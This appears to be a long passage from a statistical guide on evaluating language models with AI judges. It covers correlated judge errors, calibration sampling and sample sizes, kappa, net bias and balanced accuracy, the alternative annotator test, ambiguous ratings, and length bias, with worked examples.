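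In Kohli's study, a panel of nine AI judges was right 72.0% of the time on the main set of language puzzles, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Adding more judges of the same kind would help little, because with an average error correlation of 0.39, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges (1 / 0.39). More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

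The Rwanda study shows why weighting AI judges' scores differently can't correct for a problem they all miss. The researchers weighted their best panel to match the clinicians' scores as closely as possible. It matched them on five criteria, compared with four for Claude and one for a panel with equal weights. The best panel still failed on demographic bias because all the judges gave perfect scores there, and any weighted average of perfect scores is also perfect.

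Counting each judge's vote as separate evidence makes a result look more certain than it is. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that in up to 28% of its comparisons between models, counting votes this way made one model seem significantly better than the other, but counting each pair of responses once did not.

### What improves with stronger models

Stronger models are better at judging correctness. On JudgeBench, kappa was 0.31 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4. But position bias on MT-Bench rose across the same three models, from 4.5 to 5.3 to 8.3 points. Norman and colleagues had turned off GPT-5.4's built-in reasoning, which may have affected its result. Overall, they still found less position bias in leading models than in small, cheap ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had only 0.4 points.

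Within Google's Gemini 2.5 family, the larger Pro model was slightly more biased towards markdown than Flash (0.76 against 0.72) and more biased towards length (0.40 against 0.24). Both models date from 2025, so the comparison can't show whether the strongest judges of late 2026 still have these biases.

AI judges' errors may overlap more as models improve. In one test in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 were right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models made a panel's errors more independent but didn't always improve its verdicts. A mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for those three alone.

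Rao and Callison-Burch examined the errors Jev was most confident about. The three LLM judges repeated 96% of them, compared with the roughly 50% expected if errors were independent. With each company's more expensive model, the figure was still 95%. The human raters had disagreed with each other on many of these items, so some of the supposed errors may be defensible verdicts.

### When an AI judge is the better choice

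AI judges are cheap enough to rate every response, and they usually give the same verdict when they rate a response again. In the Rwanda study, kappa between repeated runs of the same judge averaged 0.90, compared with 0.32 between two clinicians. This consistency lets a developer detect small changes between versions of a model, provided the judge's biases affect both equally.

On some expert tasks, AI judges' ratings also come close to people's. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* tested AI judges on summaries of patients' records. OpenAI's o3-mini had an agreement of 0.818 out of 1 with human evaluators and took 22 seconds per evaluation. But in GDPval, the automated grader was least reliable on the strongest models' work. AI judges can also miss faults that only the user would notice.

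AI judges can do better than hired raters when the raters lack time or knowledge. They agreed with clinicians more than lay raters did on emotional support, and with the original coders more than crowdworkers did in text classification. A developer should still check how a judge gets its results. On a set of long answers to everyday questions, Rao and Callison-Burch's three LLM judges matched the human label 65% to 72% of the time, while a single human rater matched the other raters 55% of the time. A rule based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched the human label 68% of the time.

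## Choosing which items experts rate, and how many

To measure how far hired raters, customers or an AI judge differ from experts, a developer needs a calibration set, meaning items rated both by experts and by one of these cheaper sources. The amount of expert time available limits the size of the set, and how the developer picks the items determines what the result applies to.

### Designing the sample

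1. State the quantity wanted. In the running example, it could be how many percentage points more often hired raters prefer Model A to Model B than psychologists do, on the prompts users sent last month. A bias measured on Reddit posts would be a different quantity.

2. Draw items at random from those prompts. The mix of items can change raters' errors, as Epping and colleagues found with blood cells, so a set of prompts that someone found interesting may give the wrong answer.

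3. Oversample rare or important groups, and record each item's probability of selection. A random sample of 400 prompts would include only about 40 from a group that makes up 10% of the total.

4. Hide the cheap rating from the experts, as well as the source of each response. Experts who anchor on the hired raters' choice would make the bias look smaller than it is.

5. Randomise the order of the responses separately for each item, as *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) did in a comparison of AI and human answers. An AI judge should see both orders, since the three in Jha's study reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items after a swap.

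6. Keep a set that nobody tunes on. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, counts even reading the disagreements and rewording the judge's prompt as cheating, because the judge will then do better on the labelled items than on new ones. A developer who wants to improve the prompt needs a separate batch of labels for that.

After oversampling a group, the developer needs to weight each group by its real share to estimate the overall bias. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 prompts come from people in distress, and the raters' bias towards A is 36 points on these and 6 points on the rest. If experts label 200 prompts from each group, the plain average is 21 points, but the weighted average is 0.1 × 36 + 0.9 × 6 = 9 points. If ratings vary equally in both groups, the 95% interval for the overall bias is about 28% wider than 400 random prompts would give, but the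 developer has five times as many labelled prompts from people in distress.

### How many items

Each item scores +1 if the hired rater prefers A and the expert prefers B, −1 for the reverse, and 0 if they agree. The average score is the net bias, *b*. Since +1 and −1 both square to 1, the average squared score is the disagreement rate, *d*, and the variance of the scores is *d* − *b*². If *d* is 0.30 in the running example, the raters wrongly favour A on 19.5% of items and B on 10.5%, a net bias of nine percentage points.

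With *n* random items, the standard error of the average is √((d − b²) / n). By the usual convention, a bias is significant if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true bias must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting *b* equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for *n* gives:

n = 7.84 × (d − b²) / b²

The table shows how many items this requires. The costs are based on a hypothetical price of $8 per expert rating and two ratings per item.

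| Net bias to detect | Items if d = 0.10 | Items if d = 0.30 | Items if d = 0.50 | Cost if d = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 points | 89 | 283 | 477 | $4,500 |
| 5 points | 306 | 933 | 1,561 | $15,000 |
| 2 points | about 1,950 | about 5,900 | about 9,800 | $94,000 |

Detecting a bias half as large requires experts to rate roughly four times as many items. A developer who cares about two-point differences between models may therefore be unable to afford enough labels to rule out a two-point bias.

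Detecting a bias also takes fewer items than measuring it precisely. With 283 items, the 95% interval extends about 6 points either side of the estimate, so an estimate of 9 points is compatible with a true bias of 3 to 15 points. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either side takes about 1,250 items, which cost $20,000.

The developer won't know *d* in advance but can estimate it roughly from a pilot of 50 random items. If raters can declare ties, a tie counts as half a win for each model, and the average squared difference replaces *d*.

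McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement, is the standard test for these data. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* found that the "mid-p" version needs at most about three more pairs than the simplest version to reach the same power, while the exact conditional version has considerably less power.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each model or condition, and his software reports no corrected statistics with fewer than 15. These are the minimums for the statistical correction to work properly, and they are far too low for detecting modest biases. With 30 items and *d* = 0.30, a bias would have to be about 25 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

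### More items or more raters per item

A developer who can afford 1,000 expert ratings could have 1,000 items rated once or 100 items rated ten times. For an average such as the net bias, the variance has two parts, where *N* is the number of items and *K* the number of ratings per item:

variance = (variation between items) / N + (variation between raters) / (N × K)

The second part depends only on the total number of ratings. With a fixed budget, adding raters per item reduces *N* and makes the first part larger, so one rating per item gives the most precise average.

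Measuring how much raters disagree about an item takes many ratings of that item. A single rating can't show whether raters would split 9 to 1 or 6 to 4. If 60% of all raters would prefer A, the share who prefer A in a sample of ten has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, and in a sample of 100 about 5 points.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a study from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, explored this trade-off by simulation. They fitted their simulator to five sets of human labels. It then generated answers from one model that followed the human distribution and from another with added noise. The researchers looked for the smallest budget at which a statistical test could tell the two models apart, and the number of ratings per item that worked best at that budget:

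| Human labels | Comparing majority labels | Comparing the spread of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings, 1 per item | 1,000 ratings, 120 per item |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings, 1 per item | 500 ratings, 80 per item |
| Offensive text, raters from 21 countries | 2,500 ratings, 2 per item | 1,000 ratings, 140 per item |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 ratings, 1 per item | 250 ratings, 40 per item |
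| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 ratings, 100 per item | 250 ratings, 240 per item |

In *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google's website, Korn and Welty (2026) warn that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. That fits the right-hand column, but for majority labels, one or two ratings per item worked best in four of the five cases.

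The high numbers in the right-hand column also call for caution, because a budget of 1,000 ratings at 140 per item covers only about seven items. Seven could be enough in the simulation because the worse model's answers were noisier on every item. A real model may do well on most prompts but badly on prompts about family quarrels, and a sample of seven could easily include none of those. The researchers did not test other patterns of error or collect new data to check their results.

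Other studies also differ on whether to collect more ratings per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) resampled real ratings and got more stable rankings of systems from one rating per document than from two ratings on half as many documents. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) used simulation and found that as many as 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible.

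Whether to spend a budget for expert reference labels on more items or on more raters per item depends on the question being asked. "Does the response endorse a claim nobody can check?" should have one answer, so the money is better spent on more items. Raters will differ on "Do you find this response supportive?", and a developer who wants to know the range of their answers needs many raters for each response.

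A developer who only wants the net bias doesn't need a second expert rating for every item, although second ratings are still useful for finding mistakes and measuring how often experts disagree. Suppose using one psychologist per item adds noise and raises *d* from 0.30 to 0.36. Detecting a nine-point bias then takes 341 items, which cost about $2,700 instead of $4,500. Having a second psychologist rate a random fifth of the items brings the total to about $3,300. Labels used individually, for instance to train a model, still need two ratings each.

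The number of different experts also matters. If the same two psychologists rate everything and one is unusually strict about warmth, that strictness affects the ratings of the whole set, however many items it contains. A follow-up study, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for the same people having labelled whole batches of toxic comments, and the number of ratings needed to compare majority labels rose from 500 to 2,500. A developer should therefore divide the items at random among perhaps ten psychologists.

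### Sending experts the items that need them

When items are sampled at random, experts spend much of their time on easy ones. Several methods are designed to direct that time to the items where expert ratings would be most useful.

One approach is to predict how much a human rating would help. Miranda and colleagues did this in *Hybrid Preferences*, which produced the MultiPref dataset. According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), their method considers many ways of dividing comparisons between people and an AI model, predicts how well a reward model trained on each mixture would perform, and picks the mixture predicted to do best. Miranda and colleagues tested the resulting reward models, including on choosing the best of several responses, but did not test whether these models improved a language model trained with them.

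A simpler router sends items to AI by default. Shi and colleagues instructed a language model to choose a human only when an item clearly matched one of a few patterns where people had done better than AI. This rule depends on those patterns holding for new items and newer models.

Disagreement between models can also show where experts are needed. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models from different companies classify 6,595 remarks by maths tutors, using an early version of the experts' instructions. The researchers then selected 120 remarks on which the models disagreed, favouring those that added new combinations of competing labels. Two education experts labelled these remarks and explained their reasons without seeing the models' labels. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then used the experts' answers to rewrite the instructions.

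On 4,032 separate expert labels, the models' combined accuracy was 53.4% with the early instructions, 57.8% with instructions that the experts had refined over six months, and 64.9% with the new ones. The new labels took each expert about three hours, but both had already spent those six months learning the task. Because He and colleagues did not also try 120 randomly chosen remarks, the gain may come more from the experts' explanations than from the choice of items.

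When there is only one judge, a developer can send experts the items the judge is unsure about. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) asks the model to state its confidence and uses the answer to decide which items people should label. Zrnic and Candès (2024) give a general version in *Active Statistical Inference*. If a judge puts the probability that A is better at *p*, its uncertainty is twice the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. This is 1 when *p* is 0.5, and 0.2 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. Each item's chance of going to an expert is proportional to the judge's uncertainty about it, so experts sometimes check even fairly confident verdicts.

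Having experts rate mainly pairs from closely matched models, where raters might be expected to disagree most, would have done little to find more disagreements between crowdworkers and experts in MultiPref. Jha found that the two groups' majority labels differed on 48% of comparisons between the most closely matched models and 51% of those between the most unequal ones.

### Why disputed items alone give the wrong answer

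The items most useful for improving instructions can be a poor sample for measuring bias. Suppose a panel of AI judges rates 1,000 pairs and has a net bias of 9 points towards Model A. The judges are unanimous on 700 pairs, where the bias is 12 points because they all like A's longer responses. They are split on the other 300, where the bias is only 2 points. A developer who sends experts only the split pairs will estimate the bias at 2 points instead of 9. Replacing the panel's verdicts on those pairs with the experts' would reduce the overall bias only from 9 points to 8.4.

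With other numbers, the disputed pairs could exaggerate the bias instead. In both cases, they cannot reveal errors that all the judges share. Kohli's nine judges were wrong in about 9% of their unanimous verdicts, and a filter for disagreement would have sent none of those to an expert. A filter based on stated confidence has a similar weakness if the judge is confidently wrong about long responses.

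The developer can still favour disputed items, provided the others also have a known chance of selection. In the example, experts could label 60% of the split pairs and 15% of the unanimous ones, chosen at random, which makes 180 + 105 = 285 items. Each labelled item then counts for the number of items it represents. If *x* is the +1, −1 or 0 recorded for an item, π is its probability of selection and *N* is the size of the full set, the estimate is:

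net bias = (1 / N) × the sum of x / π over the labelled items

A split pair counts as 1 / 0.60, or about 1.7 pairs, and a unanimous pair as 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7. The estimate is then (300 × 2 + 700 × 12) / 1,000 = 9 points, apart from sampling error. The weighting works because an item with a 15% chance of selection counts about 6.7 times when it is selected and zero times otherwise, so on average it contributes its own value.

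Very small selection probabilities make this estimate unstable. If an item has a 0.5% chance of selection, it counts as 200 items when it is chosen, so one confident mistake by the model could move the estimate by 20 points in a set of 1,000. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) found that choosing items strictly by a model's stated confidence often produced wide intervals for this reason. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) mixes targeted selection with uniform random selection so that no probability falls to zero. If every item has at least a 5% chance, a single item can move the estimate by at most 2 points in the same set.

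Having experts focus on items where an AI judge is weak may save fewer ratings than expected. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, considers 1,000 items in two equal groups. An AI judge's ratings explain 80% of the variation in experts' ratings in one group and 30% in the other. When both kinds of rating are combined, matching the precision of 200 expert ratings alone takes at least 94 expert ratings, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. By Kim's formula, sampling both groups at the same rate takes only about 101. A bad split, with 150 from the first group and 45 from the second, takes 195. A developer who guesses wrongly about where the judge is weak can therefore need far more extra expert ratings than a good guess would save.

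Across 37 text-labelling tasks, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) compared random selection with two methods that favour items a model is unsure about. The labels led to wrong statistical conclusions about as often whichever method was used. Random selection is therefore a good default for measuring an overall bias, and oversampling is most useful when the developer needs a separate answer for a small group.

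Weighting cannot correct for a group of items that experts never see, because it can only increase the influence of items in the sample. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to build training data for reward models, annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial comparisons and discarded pairs they could not decide. This may be sensible for training, but a bias estimate from the remaining pairs would contain no information about the ambiguous ones.

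*CropReward* (2026), a dataset of preferences between ways of cropping a photograph, avoids this gap. Five AI judges voted on each of 106,995 pairs. Two human annotators then labelled each unanimous pair, four labelled each pair with a clear majority and one or two dissenting votes, and six labelled each of the most divided pairs. The annotators did not see the votes, and their labels alone decided the result. Labelling every pair is usually too expensive when the annotators must be experts, but a developer can apply the same principle by sending experts a small random share of the items on which all the judges agree.

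## Measuring agreement and the direction of the bias

Suppose experts and an AI judge have both rated 200 comparisons of models A and B, with no ties:

| | Experts choose A | Experts choose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses A | 75 | 39 | 114 |
| Judge chooses B | 21 | 65 | 86 |
| Total | 96 | 104 | 200 |

The experts prefer A in 48% of comparisons and the judge prefers A in 57%, the same win rates as in the earlier example with hired raters. In the table below, a win for A is the positive outcome.

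| Statistic | Calculation | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | (75 + 65) / 200 | 70% | How often the judge and the experts make the same choice |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.70 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) | 0.40 | Agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most possible |
| Sensitivity | 75 / 96 | 0.78 | How often the judge picks A when the experts do |
| Specificity | 65 / 104 | 0.625 | How often the judge picks B when the experts do |
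| Youden's J | 0.78 + 0.625 − 1 | 0.41 | How well the judge separates wins for A from wins for B |
| Net bias | (39 − 21) / 200 | +9 points | Which model the judge favours, and by how much |

The 0.497 in the kappa row is the agreement expected by chance. If two raters chose at random, one picking A 57% of the time and the other 48%, they would both pick A in 0.57 × 0.48 of cases and both pick B in 0.43 × 0.52, which adds up to 0.497.

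The net bias has a standard error of 3.8 points, by the formula used earlier for sample size, and a 95% interval from about +1.5 to +16.5. The judge probably favours A, but the bias could be trivial or very large. The experts' 48% has a 95% interval from 41% to 55%, so these 200 comparisons are better evidence that the judge favours A than that B is the better model.

### Equal agreement, different bias

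Now suppose the developer tries three judges on the same 200 pairs. Each judge is wrong on 60 of them, but the errors fall differently:

| Judge alone chooses A | Experts alone choose A | Agreement | Kappa | J | Judge's win rate for A | Net bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 48% | 0 |
| 39 | 21 | 70% | 0.40 | 0.41 | 57% | +9 points |
| 60 | 0 | 70% | 0.41 | 0.42 | 78% | +30 points |

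The third judge scores slightly higher than the others on kappa and J, but it overstates A's win rate by 30 points. A developer who reports only agreement or kappa therefore leaves out the error that matters most for a win rate.

Net bias is just as incomplete on its own. The first judge has none, but it is wrong on 30% of pairs, which makes it a poor source of labels for training a reward model. A judge that picked A at random 48% of the time would have no net bias either. The developer should report the disagreement rate and the net bias together, or publish the four counts, from which anyone can calculate both.

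Correlation, a common statistic for graded scores, can also be high when a judge is biased. If experts give three responses 2, 3 and 4 and the judge gives them 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1.0, although the judge scores every response one point too high. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) compared 54 AI judges with three annotators who had scored 1,994 answers for accuracy. Thirty-six judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average score. Nine of these failed a second test, which required a judge's kappa with the annotators to be close to or above the annotators' kappa with one another. The cut-off for "close" is unreliable because it depends on the spread in kappa among only three pairs of annotators. A simpler check is to report, alongside the correlation, the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts' for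 each model.

### How much raw agreement overstates a judge

Papers that recommend an AI judge often give its raw agreement with people as the main result. Norman and colleagues tested how misleading this is by collecting about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, a set of response pairs with the better one already marked. Raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark, and the gap on MT-Bench was 33.8 to 41.3 points.

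Some gap is inevitable because the two scales start in different places. A judge that guesses between two equally common answers scores 50% on agreement and 0 on kappa. If *p* is the agreement rate, kappa is then 2*p* − 1 and the gap is 1 − *p*. With three equally common answers, as when ties are allowed, the gap is only half as large. The last column below applies these formulas to the judges' average agreement:

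| Benchmark | Average agreement | Average gap between agreement and kappa | Gap that chance would produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 83% | 38.6 points | 8 points |
| JudgeBench | 79% | 23.7 points | 21 points |
| RewardBench | 91% | 10.2 points | 9 points |

Chance explains nearly all of the gap on JudgeBench and RewardBench but less than a quarter of it on MT-Bench, where the handling of ties probably explains most of the rest. So before trusting a claim of 85% agreement, a reader needs to know how the researchers counted ties and how common each answer was.

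The choice of statistic can also change which judge ranks first. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the higher agreement (96.4% against 95.6%), while Claude Opus 4.6 had the higher kappa (0.88 against 0.84).

Norman and colleagues recommend that developers report kappa, show each pair in both orders, repeat the judgments at least three times, and test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one about preferences and one about correctness. None of these steps measures whether the judge favours a particular model more than people do, so developers should also report the net bias.

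### Choosing a judge by balanced accuracy

Kappa has another weakness: it changes with the mix of items, even when the judge is no better or worse at recognising each kind. Suppose the judge in the worked example kept its sensitivity and specificity, but the experts preferred A in only 10% of comparisons. Kappa would fall from 0.40 to 0.17, while J would stay at 0.41.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue that J is the right basis for choosing a judge that checks responses one at a time, for example for a safety violation. If a share *x* of a model's responses really have the fault, the judge will report it in a share *y*:

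y = sensitivity × x + (1 − specificity) × (1 − x)

Subtracting this equation for one model from the same equation for another gives a simple result:

measured difference = J × true difference

Suppose Model A endorses a claim nobody can check in 30% of its responses and Model B does so in 20%. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.78 and a specificity of 0.625 would flag about 50% of Model A's responses and 46% of Model B's, so the ten-point difference shrinks to four. The developer would need about eight times as many responses to detect the difference as with a perfect judge. Solving the first equation for *x* is also one way to correct a score.

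Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which equals (J + 1) / 2. For this judge, it is 0.70. It ranks judges in the same order as J, but Collot and colleagues prefer it because its scale is more familiar.

In a case from their own work at Meta, 8.3% of 1,000 labelled responses were violations. One judge caught 76% of the violations and correctly passed 85% of the acceptable responses. The other caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge had higher ordinary accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most responses were acceptable. The first had a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, and would preserve more of the difference between two models. A team that uses the judge to block responses may have other priorities, since it has to weigh missed violations against false alarms.

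Collot and colleagues also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five models. In 75.2% of these choices, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy was also the one that ranked the models best, compared with 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1, a common measure that ignores correct negative verdicts. The size of this advantage may not carry over to real projects, because the simulation drew each judge's error rates at random between 0 and 1, which made about half of the judges worse than guessing.

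The argument for J also has two limits when applied to preference ratings. Collot and colleagues wrote it for responses judged singly, and they consider ordinary accuracy suitable for pairwise comparisons, where the first and second responses usually win about equally often. They assume that the judge makes errors at the same rate for every model, which is untrue of a judge that favours one of them.

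For example, suppose 20% of each model's responses have a fault, and the judge wrongly flags 5% of the sound responses from either model. It catches 90% of Model B's faults but only 50% of Model A's, because A's warm tone makes them harder to notice. The judge will report faults in 22% of B's responses and 14% of A's. Its J for the two models combined is 0.65, which looks acceptable, but the eight-point difference comes entirely from the judge missing more of A's faults. Calculating sensitivity and specificity separately for each model would reveal the problem, though this requires enough expert labels for both.

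### The alternative annotator test

None of these statistics tells a developer how high a score is high enough. Experts also disagree with one another, so even a good expert would fall short of 100%. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the judge with individual people:

1. At least three people label the same random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels it too.

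2. The researcher sets one person aside. On each item, the researcher counts how many of the remaining people the judge agrees with, and how many the person set aside agrees with.

3. The researcher calculates the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as that person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Equal results count towards both shares.

4. The researcher subtracts an allowance from the person's share, because people cost more than the judge. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The judge wins if its share is significantly higher than what remains.

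5. The researcher repeats this for every person and adjusts the significance tests for their number. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

Suppose the judge matches the other psychologists better than Dr Lee does on 12 of 100 items, Dr Lee matches them better on 20, and they do equally well on 68. The judge then does at least as well as Dr Lee on 80% of items, and she does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The allowance for experts lowers the threshold the judge has to beat to 68%, and it does so significantly (p = 0.02 before the adjustment). It can therefore win against Dr Lee while being somewhat worse than her. With the crowdworkers' allowance, the threshold would be 78%, and the judge's two-point lead would not be significant. Anyone who reports a pass should state the allowance and the reason for it.

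Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of them with some form of prompt. With a plain prompt, none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. Results also varied by criterion. On a dataset in which experts had rated AI models' emotional support for queer teenagers, every model passed on sensitivity but failed on four of the ten qualities. The failures were often on qualities that required more emotional intelligence or understanding of context. A developer should therefore run the test on each criterion separately.

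The original test needs people who have labelled many of the same items, but large projects often spread items across many raters. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and measures whether agreement within the group falls. The judge passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%, after allowing for sampling error. The test often needed only about 100 items. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, the judge passed in 35.3% of the 201 combinations tried, or 47.3% with the best prompt for each.

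A judge that passes either test can stand in for one of these annotators, but its answers may still be wrong. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for items with fixed categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the annotators' majority answer. If most lay raters overlook that a response endorses the user's account of her sister, a judge that notices this will score lower than one that also overlooks it.

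When annotators are mostly right, a pass is better evidence of accuracy. Omar and colleagues could check this on one set of images with known correct labels, where people were right 94% of the time on average. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

The tests are less informative when people barely agree. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1 on a scale where 0 is chance. They recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2, and most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs fell below that. MultiPref was an exception at 0.28, and replacing one human label with Gemini 3.1 Pro's raised its agreement to 0.33. The test doesn't account for who gave each label, so we can't tell from this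 result whether the model agreed more with the crowdworkers or the experts.

A variant of the test by Calderon and colleagues is more suitable for a developer who wants to know whether a judge is closer to expert opinion than hired raters are. It compares how well the judge and the non-experts each match a single expert. Here too, a careless group of non-experts is easy to beat, so the developer should report how they were recruited and how well they agreed with each other. All versions of the test count matches but ignore the direction of disagreements, so a judge that passes may still favour Model A.

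### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes two different ratings of the same response are both reasonable. If Model A tells the woman "that sounds really selfish", one psychologist might say it endorses her view of her sister, while another might say it reflects her feelings. A third might accept either reading but have to pick one because the form allows only one answer.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied how such forced choices affect the selection of a judge. They cause problems when people and judges settle borderline cases differently. Suppose experts rate 100 responses for endorsement, of which 70 are clear and 30 could reasonably go either way. When they have to choose, the experts cautiously mark all 30 as endorsement. Judge 1 rates every clear response correctly but marks none of the borderline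 ones as endorsement. Judge 2 marks all the borderline ones as endorsement but gets 15 clear responses wrong.

| | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear responses rated correctly | 70 of 70 | 55 of 70 |
| Borderline responses rated as the experts chose | 0 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Agreement with the experts' forced choices | 70% | 85% |
| Ratings the experts would accept | 100% | 85% |

A developer who goes by agreement would select Judge 2, the only one that makes real mistakes.

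The remedy is to have experts mark every answer they consider reasonable. For each response, the developer can then compare the judge's answer with the share of experts who would accept "yes" and the share who would accept "no". To count the responses that contain endorsement, someone still has to decide what share of experts must accept "yes" before a response counts. Guerdan and colleagues treat this cut-off as a policy decision. When raters must choose only one answer, that decision depends on each rater's habits.

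*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, an early draft, tested five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The judge selected by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one selected by the paper's own method. The final version reports improvements of up to 31%.

Developers who start collecting every acceptable answer can still use their older forced-choice labels. The draft shows mathematically how to estimate the full set of acceptable answers from those labels, provided the developer knows how often a rater who chose "yes" would also have accepted "no". Experts could supply that figure by rating a sample of the items both ways. For new labels, an easier option is to add a "maybe" and instruct raters to use it whenever both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. For preference pairs, the equivalent is "either choice is defensible". This differs from a tie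 because a rater may see two good but conflicting reasons rather than two equally good responses.

Such pairs could account for the entire bias in the worked example. Suppose the experts would have accepted either choice on 18 of the 39 pairs where only the judge chose A, and would accept only their own choice on all other pairs. If each of the 18 counts as half a win for each model, A's win rate is 52.5%, so the judge's 57% is 4.5 points too high and the experts' 48% is 4.5 points too low.

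## Finding which features of a response the bias follows

In the 200 comparisons, the judge prefers Model A nine percentage points more often than the experts do. To find out which features of the responses this bias follows, developers usually first check those that have misled raters elsewhere, such as length, position, formatting and tone.

### Changing one feature at a time

In a controlled edit, the developer records the judge's verdict on a pair of responses, changes one feature, and asks for a new verdict. The edit might swap the order of the responses, pad one with words that add no information, make its tone warmer, or change its source label. Changing the label is a particularly clean test because the text stays the same, so Chae and colleagues could attribute the higher scores for items labelled "own selections" to the label itself.

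The developer should count changed verdicts in both directions. Suppose padding Model A's responses in 100 pairs makes the judge switch to A in 18 pairs and away from A in 4, a net shift of 14 percentage points towards the longer responses. Some verdicts change at random, so the developer should also reword A's original responses without lengthening them and count again. If the judge then switches to A in 4 pairs and away from A in 4, rewording alone explains none of the 14-point shift.

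Some researchers report accuracy instead. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) measures most biases by how often a judge picks the correct response after an edit, and position bias by how often it picks the same response after the two responses swap places. An accuracy of 80% after an edit could mean that the edit had no effect or that it lowered accuracy by 15 points, so readers also need the accuracy on the unedited pairs.

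Controlled edits can change a response's quality as well as the intended feature, which is their main weakness. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) altered the reference lists of AI answers to scientific questions but left the answers unchanged. When they put in wrong publication years or shuffled the words in titles, four AI judges' preference for the response with altered references fell by 5.9 to 20.1 percentage points. The drop doesn't show bias, because the edits made the references worse. However, every judge penalised wrong past years more than future years, although a future publication date is an obvious mistake. The judges were sensitive to the references, but they may not have been assessing whether the references were valid.

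To separate bias from a change in quality, the developer can also have experts rate both versions. If padding shifts the judge's ratings 14 points towards A and the experts' ratings 3 points away from A, the padding has added 17 points of bias. Different experts should rate the padded and unpadded versions, so that no expert recognises them as two versions of the same response.

### Splitting the comparisons by length

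Padded text may not resemble the long responses that models really write. The developer should therefore also look for a length effect in the original comparisons, by separating those where A's response is longer from those where B's is:

| | Comparisons | Judge alone chooses A | Experts alone choose A | Net bias towards A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's response is longer | 120 | 32 | 8 | +20 points |
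| B's response is longer | 80 | 7 | 13 | −7.5 points |
| All | 200 | 39 | 21 | +9 points |

The two net biases differ by 27.5 points. Their standard errors are 4.9 and 5.5 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(4.9² + 5.5²), or about 7.4. The 95% interval runs from about 13 to 42 points, which is good evidence that the judge's errors vary with length.

This doesn't show in the overall figure of nine points because the errors partly cancel. The figure also depends on how often A writes the longer response. The same judge would have a net bias of about 17 points if A did so in 90% of comparisons, but only about one point if A did so in 30%, and the developer might then wrongly conclude that the judge was sound.

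Length may not explain all of the bias towards A. Suppose the judge has a fixed preference for A and a separate preference for the longer response. When A is longer, the two add up to 20 points. When B is longer, the fixed preference minus the length preference is −7.5 points. The fixed preference is then (20 − 7.5) / 2, or about 6 points, with an interval from −1 to 14. Because this interval includes zero, the developer can't yet tell whether the judge would still favour A if the responses were equally long.

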